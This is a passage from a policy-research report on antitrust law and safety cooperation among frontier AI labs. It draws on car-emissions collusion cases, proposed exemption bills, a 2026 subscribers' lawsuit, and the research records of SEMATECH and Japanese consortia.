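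Contact between staff is harder to deal with. Labs that tested each other's unreleased models would be more likely to catch a partner hiding safety problems, but they would also learn what that partner is about to sell and roughly when. A lab that knows its rivals have nothing new coming for six months has less reason to cut prices or hurry its own release. Independent testers could check the models and pass on only the safety findings, though the labs would then learn less from each other.

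## Agreements not to compete on safety, and the antitrust rules

Rivals can collude on how clean or safe their products are, as well as on price. Antitrust authorities in the United States and Europe have accused car makers of this. In each case, the companies were also doing joint technical work that was lawful in itself.

### Smog devices in the United States

By the late 1960s cars caused about 60 percent of American air pollution, according to Time, and the federal government had encouraged car makers to develop pollution-control devices together. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. It claimed they had worked together since 1953 to delay the devices.

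The suit relied on Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against agreements that restrain trade. In *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1970), the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California described the charge as a conspiracy to eliminate competition in researching, making and installing the devices, and in buying patents on them from others.

Under a 1955 agreement, the companies licensed their patents on the devices to each other. As in other information-sharing ventures, a company that invented a better device could not keep it from its rivals, so it had little reason to be first. Regulators could require a device on every car once one company had shown that it worked, which was probably another deterrent.

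No court decided whether the charge was true. A grand jury had investigated for eighteen months without indicting anyone, and the two sides settled in October 1969 without a trial. The companies refused to sign a settlement that admitted liability. States, counties and cities objected, because an admission would have helped them claim damages of their own. In a later group of private suits, *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*, the plaintiffs conceded that proving any specific delay was not part of their case. It is therefore unclear how much sooner cars would have become cleaner if the companies had competed.

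The settlement imposed no fine but restricted the companies through a court order called a consent decree. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982), the decree barred them from sharing confidential information about emission controls and from conspiring to present a united front to regulators.

The court's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982) allowed the companies to do otherwise lawful joint research on the devices, but prohibited them from agreeing on when to install the devices or agreeing not to file individual statements with regulators. They also had to license patents from the 1955 pool free to anyone who asked in writing. If they agreed to restrict publicity about their research, they had to send the Justice Department a copy of the agreement. The modified judgment expired after five years.

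### Diesel exhaust in Europe

The European Commission found a similar problem at Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group. Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, which are harmful to breathe. A car can remove them from its exhaust by injecting a urea solution called AdBlue. More AdBlue removes more of them, but requires a bigger AdBlue tank or more frequent refills.

The companies held regular technical meetings about this system. In July 2021, the Commission found that between June 2009 and October 2014 they had agreed on tank sizes and on how far a car should travel between refills. They had also reached a common understanding of how much AdBlue an average car would use. Each company could then be confident that the others would not compete by cleaning exhaust better than the law required, although the technology to do so was available.

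The Commission objected to only part of the joint work, and told the companies that they could standardise the AdBlue filler neck, discuss quality standards for the fluid and develop a software platform for dosing it.

The Commission fined Volkswagen €502 million and BMW €373 million, a total of €875 million. Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million because it had revealed the cartel. All three admitted their part and settled. The Commission reduced the fines because it had never before prohibited a cartel solely for restricting technical development. It treated the agreement as illegal by its nature, so it did not have to show how much extra pollution it had caused.

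In the earlier two-lab illustration, joint budgets reduced safety effort when a safer product would have taken many customers from the rival. The German companies got a similar result without a joint budget, by agreeing on the size of a tank. Frontier labs could do the same by agreeing on how many days of safety testing a new model should get. But they could build a test together without making any such agreement.

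### The American rules

Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds, such as price fixing, as illegal per se, condemning them without considering any justification. Joint research is normally judged by the rule of reason, while a bare agreement to limit output is normally illegal per se.

The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 guarantees the rule of reason for joint research, and Congress extended it to joint production in 1993. The act also limits damages for ventures that notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The winner of a private antitrust suit can normally collect three times its loss, but it can collect only the loss itself if the venture has notified both agencies. A venture that illegally cost its customers $10 million would then owe them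 $10 million instead of $30 million. To qualify, the members must file within 90 days of signing a written agreement, naming themselves and describing the venture's aims.

The protection does not cover exchanges of information about prices, costs or sales unless the research requires them. It generally does not cover restrictions on members' other research, so a safety pool could not rely on it when barring member labs from running their own safety projects. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, points out that the protection also excludes agreements to restrict output.

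In guidelines published in 2000 on collaboration between competitors, the two agencies said they would normally not challenge joint research if at least three other independent research efforts could compete with it. In an industry of five similar labs, this rule would have covered joint research by two of them but not by three. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, saying the document relied on outdated policy statements and did not reflect how the law had developed. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, voted against the withdrawal.

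The agencies opened an inquiry into possible new guidelines on 23 February 2026 and took comments until 24 April. In one comment, *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors* (Abbott, 2026), a former general counsel of the FTC asked them to explicitly protect joint safety testing and joint AI research before the product stage. Abbott argued that firms abandon useful projects when the law is unclear, and that the loss is especially large in new technologies.

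The agencies were still revising the guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) noted in early August that the agencies had issued nothing on AI security. Antitrust experts were still asking for guidance in November.

### The European rules

European Union law prohibits agreements that restrict competition, expressly including those that limit technical development. A 2023 regulation automatically exempts many research agreements. Competitors can qualify if their combined share of the relevant markets is no more than 25 percent when they sign. All members must have full access to the final results and remain free to do their own research in unrelated fields, and in the same field once the joint project ends. An agreement loses the exemption if it fixes prices or limits output,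 though it may set some output targets for jointly made products.

Two frontier labs with 15 percent of the market each would together be over the limit. Their agreement could still be lawful, but they would have to be ready to show that it promoted technical or economic progress, gave consumers a fair share of the benefit, imposed only necessary restrictions and left enough competition in the market.

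The access rule could weaken members' incentive to do research, as full sharing did in the earlier models. But the regulation also lets members share costs and set budgets together for the joint project, which can offset that effect.

### What frontier labs could do together

Sharing safety test results probably carries the least antitrust risk of any kind of cooperation. A lab that tells its rivals how users got around a safeguard does not limit anyone's output. But Singh notes that the Justice Department regards some exchanges of information as illegal even if they never lead to explicit price fixing. She also warns that keeping important security information from outsiders could count as a collective refusal to deal. Labs can reduce the first risk by leaving out release dates and commercial plans, and Abbott suggests having independent administrators handle sensitive information. Labs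 can reduce the second risk by publishing their findings.

Joint safety research fits the American act well if the labs put their plans in writing and notify the agencies. But Just Security argues that much of the work is too informal and fast-moving for this. A researcher who discovers a dangerous flaw may want to call a counterpart at another lab before anyone has drafted a contract. In Europe, a pool of the largest labs would probably exceed the market-share limit for the automatic exemption, so the labs would need to assess its effects on competition themselves.

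Agreed slowdowns are much harder to defend. Felstead's article on pauses compares several versions of the test-based pausing scheme mentioned earlier, which Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed:

- If each lab decides for itself whether to pause, there is little antitrust risk, because Section 1 applies only to agreements.
- If the labs sign a joint commitment, a court might treat it as an illegal limit on output without considering the safety benefits.
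- If each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor, the arrangement is easier to defend. But one lab's failed test would still stop work at another, much as a direct agreement would.

The features that would make a pause work also increase the legal risk. Labs would want written commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating, and all of these would help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed.

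The car makers were accused of agreeing to do less about a public harm. Labs that paused would be agreeing to do more, but that might not protect them under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is beneficial. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to labs, since an AI catastrophe would mostly harm people who had bought nothing from them. But a lab's lawyers would have to consider the risk of years of litigation even if they expected to win.

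### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling for AI companies to cooperate in slowing development. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies in a federal court in California.

Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They argue that the companies agreed to progress more slowly than they would have under competition, which would make subscriptions less valuable. They object to the alleged private agreement, not to the companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

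The plaintiffs' main difficulty is likely to be proving that the companies had an agreement. Several executives can say publicly that slower development would be wise without committing their companies to anything. But an antitrust agreement does not have to be written or secret, and a public promise to slow down if others do could look like an offer that rivals then accepted. The subscribers would also have to show that they lost something, which would be hard if the companies kept improving their products at the usual pace.

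The case is at an early stage, and no ruling on its merits was public by early December 2026. It does not directly challenge joint safety research, but it may make labs more cautious about any meeting where pace might come up.

### Whether labs need an exemption

In his essay, Amodei asked the government to help labs talk to each other, or at least to issue a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome federal safety requirements but did not think companies had to wait for an exemption or new legislation to start work. The two positions are compatible if Altman meant research and testing, because a waiver would matter most for discussions about slowing down.

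Just Security offers some evidence that antitrust fears prevent useful cooperation. Its example is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. American labs say Chinese companies are doing this with the labs' models on an industrial scale. Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, testified that its members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and that antitrust concerns had kept them from discussing how to counter it.

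Much of this evidence comes from the companies that would benefit from an exemption. The Just Security article is not neutral either, because it was written by people at the Law Reform Institute, which helped to shape a bill on the subject. The article acknowledges that commercial and personal rivalries may also keep labs from cooperating.

Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced that bill in July 2026 with two House members. It would protect cooperation on six kinds of AI security risk, including help with making weapons, theft by hostile states and loss of human control. It would cover both sharing information and agreeing to delay the development or release of models. A company that relied on it would have to prove it had acted in good faith and only to reduce those risks. The company would also have to notify the Justice Department before joining a coordinated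 delay, and the department could ask a court to stop harmful conduct.

*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence policy bill.

Legislation could stop customers and state governments from suing, which guidelines cannot do. In guidelines, the agencies can only say what they themselves intend to prosecute. The government used both for cybersecurity. The agencies issued a statement in 2014 to reassure companies about sharing information on threats, and Congress added a legal exemption in 2015.

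Opponents fear that companies would use safety as an excuse to restrict competition. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) consulted a panel of antitrust experts in November. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another argued that the agencies have neither the authority nor the expertise to weigh safety against competition, and that accepting safety as a justification would invite many others. A third preferred direct regulation of AI, arguing that the major developers had already shown that their incentives do not lead them to prevent the risks.

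The political prospects for an exemption look poor. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, has said that there is "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption, and President Trump has rejected calls for regulation. Ferguson questioned the companies' sincerity in asking for safety rules and antitrust exemptions at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that in October the administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out. The EU's top antitrust enforcer has argued that competition reduces the risks of AI.

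Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law gives labs more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. Labs can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a proposed project. Just Security objects that this often takes months. Singh replies that the department moved faster during the COVID-19 pandemic, when it reviewed joint efforts to supply medicines and protective equipment. A review seems practical for a planned research programme, but not for a flaw that labs need to discuss the same day. A letter also does not bind private plaintiffs, so it would be less useful for a slowdown than for research, where the 1984 act already limits damages.

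The case for an exemption is therefore stronger for urgent warnings than for planned research, which existing law already accommodates. An exemption for slowdowns is the most contentious, because labs need legal protection most there, but the public also has the most to lose if the agreement turns out to be a cartel. Felstead suggests that Congress could largely avoid this problem by requiring developers to stop when a model reaches specified danger thresholds. Companies that stopped because the law required it would not be conspiring with each other.

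## SEMATECH: did the consortium raise or cut research spending?

American chip makers once had the same complaint about antitrust law that AI companies have now. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, recalled in the National Research Council's *The U.S. Experience* (2003) that antitrust worries had kept chip makers from discussing their work openly except at certain conferences. They founded SEMATECH (short for "semiconductor manufacturing technology") in 1987, three years after Congress relaxed the rules for joint research. Economists have since tried to measure whether its members spent more or less on research as a result.

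### Why chip makers and the Pentagon founded it

Japan overtook the United States as the largest producer of semiconductors in 1985. According to GAO's *SEMATECH's Technological Progress and Proposed R&D Program* (1992), 75 percent of the chips on a Japanese wafer passed their electrical test in 1986, compared with 60 percent on an American one. Moore said Japanese plants also got two to three times as many wafers from the same equipment in the same time.

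The Defense Department feared that American weapons would come to depend on foreign chips. Leaders of the American chip industry, impressed by a Japanese government chip project of the 1970s, wanted a joint programme of their own. A former SEMATECH chief executive told MIT Technology Review (2011) that Charles Sporck, who ran National Semiconductor, spent so much time lobbying for the programme in Washington that he nearly let his company go under. Congress agreed to provide up to $100 million a year, which the member companies would match.

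The 14 members were AMD, AT&T, Digital Equipment, Harris, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Intel, LSI Logic, Micron, Motorola, National Semiconductor, NCR, Rockwell and Texas Instruments. Together they had about 80 percent of American chip-making capacity. SEMATECH turned away Hitachi's American subsidiary and NEC because it accepted only American-owned companies.

Each member paid 1 percent of its semiconductor sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million, so a company with sales of $50 million paid 2 percent and one with sales of $3 billion paid half a percent. Each member had one vote on the board. Companies that joined late had to pay dues for the years they had missed, so that nobody would gain by waiting to see whether the project worked.

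Members also lent about 220 of SEMATECH's 400 technical staff. According to GAO's *Lessons Learned From SEMATECH* (1992), the members' representatives on SEMATECH's technical advisory board rated them highly. SEMATECH therefore seems to have avoided MCC's trouble with companies that offered only the staff they could spare.

The original plan was to spend more than 80 percent of the budget inside SEMATECH, mainly on a research factory. Austin won the site over 11 other finalists, as Anderson reported in *Austin Gives Big Welcome To Sematech*. The Advisory Council on Federal Participation in SEMATECH (1989) wrote that the programme would begin with memory chips with circuit lines 0.8 microns wide (a micron is a thousandth of a millimetre) and move to 0.5 microns in 1990. By the end of 1992, SEMATECH was supposed to reach 0.35 microns and put the United States back in the lead.

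### From members' secrets to shared suppliers

The factory soon ran into difficulties. Moore recalled that some members expected SEMATECH to give them the next generation of technology, while others wanted joint research on manufacturing. The members also found they could do little to improve manufacturing without running a factory at full volume.

In its second year, SEMATECH began to move its money from work on members' manufacturing processes to projects with their equipment suppliers. Ham, Linden and Appleyard (1998), in *The Evolving Role of Semiconductor Consortia in the United States and Japan*, say the main reason was that members did not want to share process technology critical to their success in the market. GAO emphasises a 1989 internal study, which found that members planned to buy less than 40 percent of the equipment for their advanced factories from American suppliers. The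 two explanations are compatible, since the study identified an urgent problem that members could work on without revealing their processes.

SEMATECH's spending on projects with equipment makers rose from under $30 million in 1989 to about $130 million in 1991, more than half of that year's budget. By 1992 it was using only about 60 percent of the Austin factory's capacity, and GAO thought a cheaper factory might have been enough.

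The change fits the theory fairly well. A chip maker can keep its own process secret, so little leaks to rivals, and a better process takes business from them. But a supplier sells its machines to many chip makers, so they all benefit from improvements, whoever paid for the research. Research on suppliers' machines therefore has high spillovers, and the models predict that joint budgets will increase it.

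Suppliers also had secrets, which they feared would leak to competing suppliers. SEMATECH therefore moved most equipment projects to the suppliers' own sites, and the suppliers generally kept the intellectual property.

Some of the benefit came from simple coordination. One supplier, Silicon Valley Group, was trying to develop 28 subsystems at once because several chip makers had asked for custom changes. A SEMATECH team ranked the requests by priority and made the top ten the standard system, which cut development time by nine months. When members began talking, they also found that many of them had been guarding similar trade secrets and struggling with the same problems.

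Frontier labs might similarly cooperate through the outside companies that build their testing or security tools. Several labs could pay to improve a tool they all use without showing each other how they train their models.

### Who left, and what happened when the subsidy ended

SEMATECH at first barred suppliers from selling equipment developed with its help to non-members for a year. The ban discouraged free-riding, but it also lost customers for the suppliers, which SEMATECH was trying to keep in business. In 1991 SEMATECH replaced the ban with a right for members to order first. The president of VLSI Research, a market research firm, warned that companies would have little reason to pay dues if outsiders got comparable benefits.

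LSI Logic and Micron announced in January 1992 that they were leaving, and Harris followed a year later. All three complained that SEMATECH had stopped developing advanced manufacturing processes to fund equipment companies instead. They objected to the choice of research, not to other members' contributions. But the new sales rule had also reduced the disadvantage of leaving, because a former member could buy the same machines six to nine months after the members.

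Small companies objected instead to the membership fee. GAO interviewed executives at ten chip makers outside SEMATECH, and most said they could not afford the minimum. The executives generally reported little or no benefit from SEMATECH's research, although five of the ten thought the consortium was making the American industry at least moderately more competitive. Moore listed the failure to attract new American members as one of SEMATECH's disappointments.

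The government had promised money for five years. When GAO asked in 1992 whether members would pay more if the government paid less, ten of the remaining 12 said they would not. Congress continued the subsidy beyond those five years, and it totalled about $850 million by the time it ended in fiscal year 1996. GAO also found that five members had charged at least $3.7 million of their SEMATECH costs to federal contracts, so the public paid slightly more than its official share.

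Flamm and Wang (2003), in *SEMATECH Revisited*, report that members contributed more after the subsidy stopped than before. They regard this as the only certain evidence that many members found SEMATECH worth the money. It does not show that members did more research, since a research cartel is profitable whether its members do more research or less. It also does not show that SEMATECH would have started without public money, which Clark McFadden, a lawyer who chaired a discussion of its history, thought unlikely.

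### Two predictions about spending

Irwin and Klenow's *High-tech R&D subsidies* (1996) is the best-known attempt to measure SEMATECH's effect on research. It considers two reasons for companies to join. Under the commitment hypothesis, members agree to pay for research that each would otherwise leave to the others, so their total spending rises. Under the sharing hypothesis, members stop paying separately for the same research, so their spending falls.

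The fee limited how much spending could rise. If members kept all their own research and added the fee, their spending would rise by at most 1 percent of sales, or about $100 million a year in total.

Spending could fall much further. Suppose there are 14 members with equal sales, each paying 1 percent of its sales, and the government matches their contributions. Each member then has access to research costing 28 percent of its own sales. If a dollar of this research is as useful to a member as 10 cents of its own research, the member can cut its own research by 2.8 percent of sales and know as much as before. Including the 1 percent fee, its total research spending falls by 1.8 percent of sales.

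Irwin and Klenow compared members with other American companies classified as chip makers, using data on 71 firms from 1970 to 1993. The sample included only six of SEMATECH's 14 members because it was limited to companies whose main business was semiconductors, which excluded IBM and Hewlett-Packard, among others. Members' research spending rose from an average of 10.5 percent of sales before 1988 to 11.4 percent afterwards, but non-members' rose more, from 7.4 to 11.3 percent.

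They estimated that membership had reduced research spending by 1.0 to 1.8 percent of sales, after controlling for lasting differences between firms, industry-wide changes, each firm's age and its research in the previous year. They took 1.4 percent as a typical figure. At that rate, the members in the sample would have spent $2.2 billion in 1991 instead of $2.5 billion, a fall of about 12 percent, and the whole sample's research spending would have been about 9 percent lower.

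Irwin and Klenow's estimates have a wide margin of error. In one, members' research spending fell by 1.3 percent of sales, with a standard error of 0.49. That gives a 95 percent range of 0.3 to 2.3 percent, or roughly $70 million to $470 million a year. Irwin and Klenow also asked the members, but only five replied. Three said SEMATECH had not changed their total research spending, and two said it had let them spend less.

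### Why a cut in spending may not be a loss

Irwin and Klenow interpret the fall in research spending as a saving on duplicate work, with no loss of knowledge. This is plausible because evaluating equipment was a large part of what SEMATECH did, and one test of a new machine could replace 14 separate tests.

But research spending can also fall because rivals agree to compete less hard, as in a research cartel with low spillovers. Flamm and Wang make this point against Irwin and Klenow, who assume that a joint commitment can only raise spending. SEMATECH did not restrict members' own research, which makes a deliberate cut less likely but does not rule one out.

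Sharing research can also raise spending. Suppose two chip makers each need $30 million of preliminary research before they can start a $20 million project of their own, and each project would earn $40 million. Neither goes ahead alone, because it would spend $50 million to earn $40 million. If they split the preliminary work, each spends $35 million and makes a profit, so their combined research spending rises from nothing to $70 million. Irwin and Klenow's prediction that spending would fall depends on SEMATECH's research replacing members' own research and not making it more valuable.

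They also disagree about the subsidy. Irwin and Klenow argue that companies have enough private reason to share research without public money. Flamm and Wang reply that research may still deserve a subsidy even if none of it leaks to rivals, because customers often gain from an invention without paying its full value to the inventor.

### A second look at the numbers

Flamm and Wang obtained some of the original data but could not reproduce many of the published results. Irwin and Klenow had apparently swapped their figures for research relative to sales and research relative to assets. Twelve of the 71 firms in the sample were not directly involved in making or designing semiconductors, and only 11, including the six SEMATECH members, made a broad range of chips.

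The table gives some of Flamm and Wang's estimates of the effect of membership, as a percentage of sales, with standard errors in brackets. The weighted estimates give more weight to firms with more assets.

| Firms compared | Unweighted | Weighted by assets |
|---|---|---|
| Original sample, to 1993 | −0.01 (0.56) | −1.53 (0.52) |
| Makers of a broad range of chips, to 1993 | −0.21 (0.90) | −1.29 (1.14) |
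| Broad and specialised chip makers, to 1993 | −0.68 (0.71) | −1.52 (0.55) |
| Makers of a broad range of chips, to 1998 | +1.24 (0.74) | −2.28 (0.92) |

All four weighted estimates are negative, and three are more than twice their standard error, but no unweighted estimate is that large relative to its standard error. The evidence for a fall in research spending therefore comes mostly from the largest companies. Flamm and Wang conclude that SEMATECH seems to have reduced its members' research spending "somewhat", to the extent that the estimates can be trusted. That is a reasonable reading, but the $300 million figure is too uncertain to measure the savings.

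### Returns to members and the industry's recovery

Research spending does not show whether the research was useful. Link, Teece and Finan (1996), in *Estimating the Benefits from Collaboration*, calculated members' private rate of return on a sample of projects that SEMATECH had completed by April 1993. Members had never tracked these benefits consistently, so the study relied on their own estimates. It counted a benefit as zero if a company would not put a number on it, which probably made the calculated return too low, but other estimates may have been too high. The study did not measure the return to society.

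Members gave GAO mixed reports in 1992. Six of the 13 that replied said they were at least breaking even overall. AT&T and Texas Instruments said they had reached that point only in 1991. Harris and LSI Logic were disappointed. NCR said it had adopted new technology 9 to 12 months sooner because of SEMATECH.

These quick results were partly by design. According to *Models for an Ultraviolet-C Research and Development Consortium*, about 80 percent of SEMATECH's research money went to projects meant to produce usable results within one to three years. SEMATECH's record is therefore weaker evidence about consortia for long-term research, which may include much of the work on how AI models reason.

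Flamm and Wang describe a study by John Horrigan of how share prices reacted to SEMATECH's technical announcements. The announcements clearly helped members that both made and used chips, such as IBM, but did little for members that only made them. Horrigan also found some evidence that non-members benefited.

SEMATECH often gets part of the credit for the American industry's recovery during these years. American factories raised the share of working chips from 60 percent in 1987 to 84 percent in 1991, and Japan's lead shrank from 19 percentage points to 9. But half of that improvement came in 1988, when SEMATECH had barely started. Irwin and Klenow point to three other causes of the recovery: the dollar had fallen, a trade agreement had limited Japanese competition, and demand had moved from memory chips towards microprocessors, where American companies such as Intel were strong.

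Moore argued that the public investment had paid off because Intel later paid more tax every quarter than the government had spent on SEMATECH in total. That argument would hold only if Intel's growth had depended on SEMATECH.

### What the comparison with non-members cannot rule out

SEMATECH may have changed how much non-members spent on research. If its work on equipment prompted them to raise their research spending from 8 to 10 percent of sales while members stayed at 11 percent, the comparison would show members cutting theirs by 2 percentage points, even though their share had not changed.

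Companies also chose whether to join. Irwin and Klenow's method removes lasting differences between members and non-members, but not differences that emerged around the time SEMATECH began. They tried to correct for this by using company size to predict membership, but size was a poor predictor.

Their results for profits suggest that such differences mattered. If members had only saved money on duplicate research, their profits should have risen by the same amount, 1.0 to 1.8 percent of sales, but the estimated rise was 5 to 7 percent. Members were probably doing better for other reasons, and fast-growing sales can lower research as a share of sales even if a company doesn't cut its research spending. Irwin and Klenow found a similar fall when they left out Intel or measured research against assets, so sales growth probably doesn't explain the whole fall.

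Company accounts also leave out the government's contribution. Some of the research that members stopped paying for may have continued at SEMATECH with public money, in which case the country saved less than the companies did.

Frontier labs could avoid some of this uncertainty by recording which safety experiments each was running before they pooled the work. If their spending later fell, they could check whether they had cut only duplicate experiments.

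## Government-sponsored consortia in Japan and Europe

SEMATECH's founders were copying a Japanese chip project, one of at least 237 research consortia that Japan's government sponsored between 1959 and 1992. European governments have paid for many more. Economists can compare these consortia to see which designs worked, but the members also received public money, which makes it harder to tell what cooperation itself achieved.

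### Japan's VLSI project

In 1975 a senior employee of the Japanese telephone company NTT visited IBM and saw what he took to be a very advanced chip for IBM's next series of computers. *The VLSI Research Project, 1976–1980* (Fransman, 1990) describes how the news spread quickly in Japan and led to a project on very large-scale integrated circuits (VLSI). The project's five members, Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba, competed in both chips and computers. *From Imitation to Innovation* (Kiyonori Sakakibara, 1983) reports that the companies disliked the plan for a joint laboratory but accepted it to get the subsidies.

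The project spent about 70 billion yen ($288 million) over four years, of which the government provided 43 percent as interest-free loans. About 100 researchers in the joint laboratory worked on basic technology that all five companies could use, mainly ways of drawing finer circuits. Two competing groups, Fujitsu–Hitachi–Mitsubishi and NEC–Toshiba, did the applied work separately. According to the National Academies' *"Hybrid" Organizations*, most of the research took place in the companies' own laboratories.

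The companies argued for half a year about where to put the joint laboratory before choosing an NEC site. The laboratory had its own entrance and dining room so that NEC would gain no advantage (Sigurdson, 2004, *VLSI Revisited*). Yasuo Tarui, the government engineer who ran it, asked the companies to lend specific researchers and mixed people from different companies in each team. Masato Nebashi, the managing director, spent much of the four years drinking with the researchers to get them to trust each other.

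The National Academies report that close observers thought the project had trouble attracting the best researchers, even though Tarui's method should have prevented companies from sending only the people they could spare, as MCC's members did. The observers blamed the project's short-term goal of catching up with IBM.

The project produced more than 1,000 patent applications, about half of them from the joint laboratory. Researchers from different companies jointly made 16 percent of the inventions. The project also built three kinds of machine for drawing circuits with electron beams. Foreign suppliers' share of the Japanese market for chip-making equipment fell from 70–80 percent in the project's first years to about 50 percent in 1980.

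Japan's economy ministry, METI, credits the project with raising the country's share of the world chip market from 28 percent in 1975 to 52 percent in 1988. That seems too generous. Sigurdson notes that chip makers kept improving the older optical methods of printing circuits, so they did not need electron beams in the 1980s, contrary to the project's expectations. He also reports that some company insiders think only the equipment makers benefited. Nikon and Canon sold equipment and services to the project, which kept them out of its discussions and did not share its results with them. They later came close to dominating the world market for machines that print circuits.

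The project probably raised research spending. Its budget averaged 17.5 billion yen a year, which Kiyonori Sakakibara estimates was two or three times what the five companies could have spent on semiconductor research. By that rough estimate, they could have spent 6 to 9 billion yen a year, but their share of the project's budget alone was about 10 billion. They might not have contributed so much without the government loans.

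Japan launched a series of similar consortia when its chip industry declined in the 1990s, with much less success. *Semiconductor Consortia in Japan* (Fujimura, 2009) describes two of them, MIRAI and Selete, which worked in the same building but exchanged almost no information except at open seminars and conferences. They ended up doing nearly the same research on insulating materials. A Selete engineer told Fujimura that the leading companies' own processes were more advanced, so they would use the consortium's only if theirs failed.

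Fujimura thinks the VLSI project had an easier task. In the 1970s the printing equipment largely determined how small a circuit could be, so the members could improve it without discussing the rest of their manufacturing. Later chips required materials, equipment and circuit designs that fitted together. Similarly, frontier labs might be able to build a test for dangerous abilities without revealing how they train their models, but a safer training method might depend on those details.

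### The Fifth Generation computer project

The Fifth Generation project, which ran from 1982 to 1992, was far more ambitious than the VLSI project but spent less than a third as much per year. It aimed to build computers that would use many processors at once to draw logical conclusions from stored knowledge. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) gives its cost as 54.15 billion yen and its staff as around 100 young engineers.

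The researchers built five models of their parallel machine, including one with 512 processors, according to the IPSJ Computer Museum. Critics complained that nothing commercial came of the project. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, reply that its main purpose was government-funded basic research that would benefit the international community, and that it was never meant to make Japanese industry more competitive.

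The VLSI project had a clear target, a deadline set by IBM's expected new computers, and members ready to use the results. The planners of the Fifth Generation project had to guess what kind of computer people would want a decade later. The project's failure to produce a commercial product shows the risk of that guess, but it is weak evidence against consortia, since a single company might have guessed wrong too. Research on controlling AI systems much more capable than today's would involve similar guesses.

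Japan's Fifth Generation project influenced how other countries organised research. Europe's ESPRIT programme and Britain's Alvey programme were responses to it. In *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, Treleaven considers this influence the project's main effect abroad, and says that European companies and universities previously had very little contact with each other.

### What joining did for Japanese companies

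Mariko Sakakibara, an economist at the University of California, Los Angeles, compiled the list of 237 consortia. She reports in *Strategic Research Partnerships in Japan* that 1,171 companies took part and that the average company belonged to between two and three consortia. The list leaves out purely private ventures because companies often kept them secret to avoid revealing the direction of their research.

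Sakakibara and Lee Branstetter first studied whether companies that joined more consortia did better research. *Japanese Research Consortia* (Branstetter and Sakakibara, 1998) measures this by patents, allowing for each company's research spending, and finds that joining one more project a year raised a company's patents per research dollar by 4 to 8 percent. The estimate depends on the statistical method, and the paper's supplementary estimates range from about 1 to 10 percent.

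The working paper by Branstetter and Sakakibara (1997) also reports that frequent participation in consortia raised companies' research spending, the opposite of what Irwin and Klenow found for SEMATECH. Branstetter and Sakakibara tried to correct for the possibility that companies joined more consortia because they were already productive. They attributed part of the benefit to increased spillovers between members.

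Their second study, *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?* (Branstetter and Sakakibara, 2002), looked at patents in the field each consortium was working on. Officials at the Japanese Patent Office matched each consortium's goals to patent classes. Branstetter and Sakakibara then counted members' patents in those classes before, during and after the project, and compared the counts with those of similar companies outside it. They had usable data on about 145 consortia that began between 1980 and 1992.

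After removing lasting differences between companies, Branstetter and Sakakibara found that consortium members gained about 5 percent in patenting, measured by American patents. Their first comparison, which allowed for earlier patents, gave a much larger figure: in the year a consortium began, its members applied for about 60 percent more patents in its field than non-members did. A consortium can hardly have produced so many inventions in its first year, so much of that gap probably reflects companies that were already expanding in the field. The 5 percent estimate is more believable, though it could still partly reflect companies that joined just as their own research was expanding.

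The timing of the patents also suggests that members held back discoveries. Their lead in patenting over non-members was about 74 percent in the fifth year, 14 percent in the eighth and 86 percent in the ninth. Half of the consortia ended between their fourth and eighth years. Before 1990, many consortia had to own the patents that came directly from their research, so a company had good reason to wait until the project ended and then patent a discovery itself.

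Branstetter and Sakakibara think this explanation is likely, but they also note that companies may have done more of their own research in the field once a project ended. The set of consortia also changes, because the data end in 1994 and only projects that began by 1985 have a ninth year. Even so, a safety pool that takes ownership of its members' discoveries could give them a reason to report those discoveries late.

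### Which consortia did best

Branstetter and Sakakibara could not observe spillovers directly, so they measured how similar the members' technologies were, assuming that companies learn more from others in the same field. If one company has 30 patents in chips and 40 in displays, and another has 40 in chips and 30 in displays, their similarity is 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1. If one had patents only in chips and the other only in displays, their similarity would be 0. The average in the data was 0.47.

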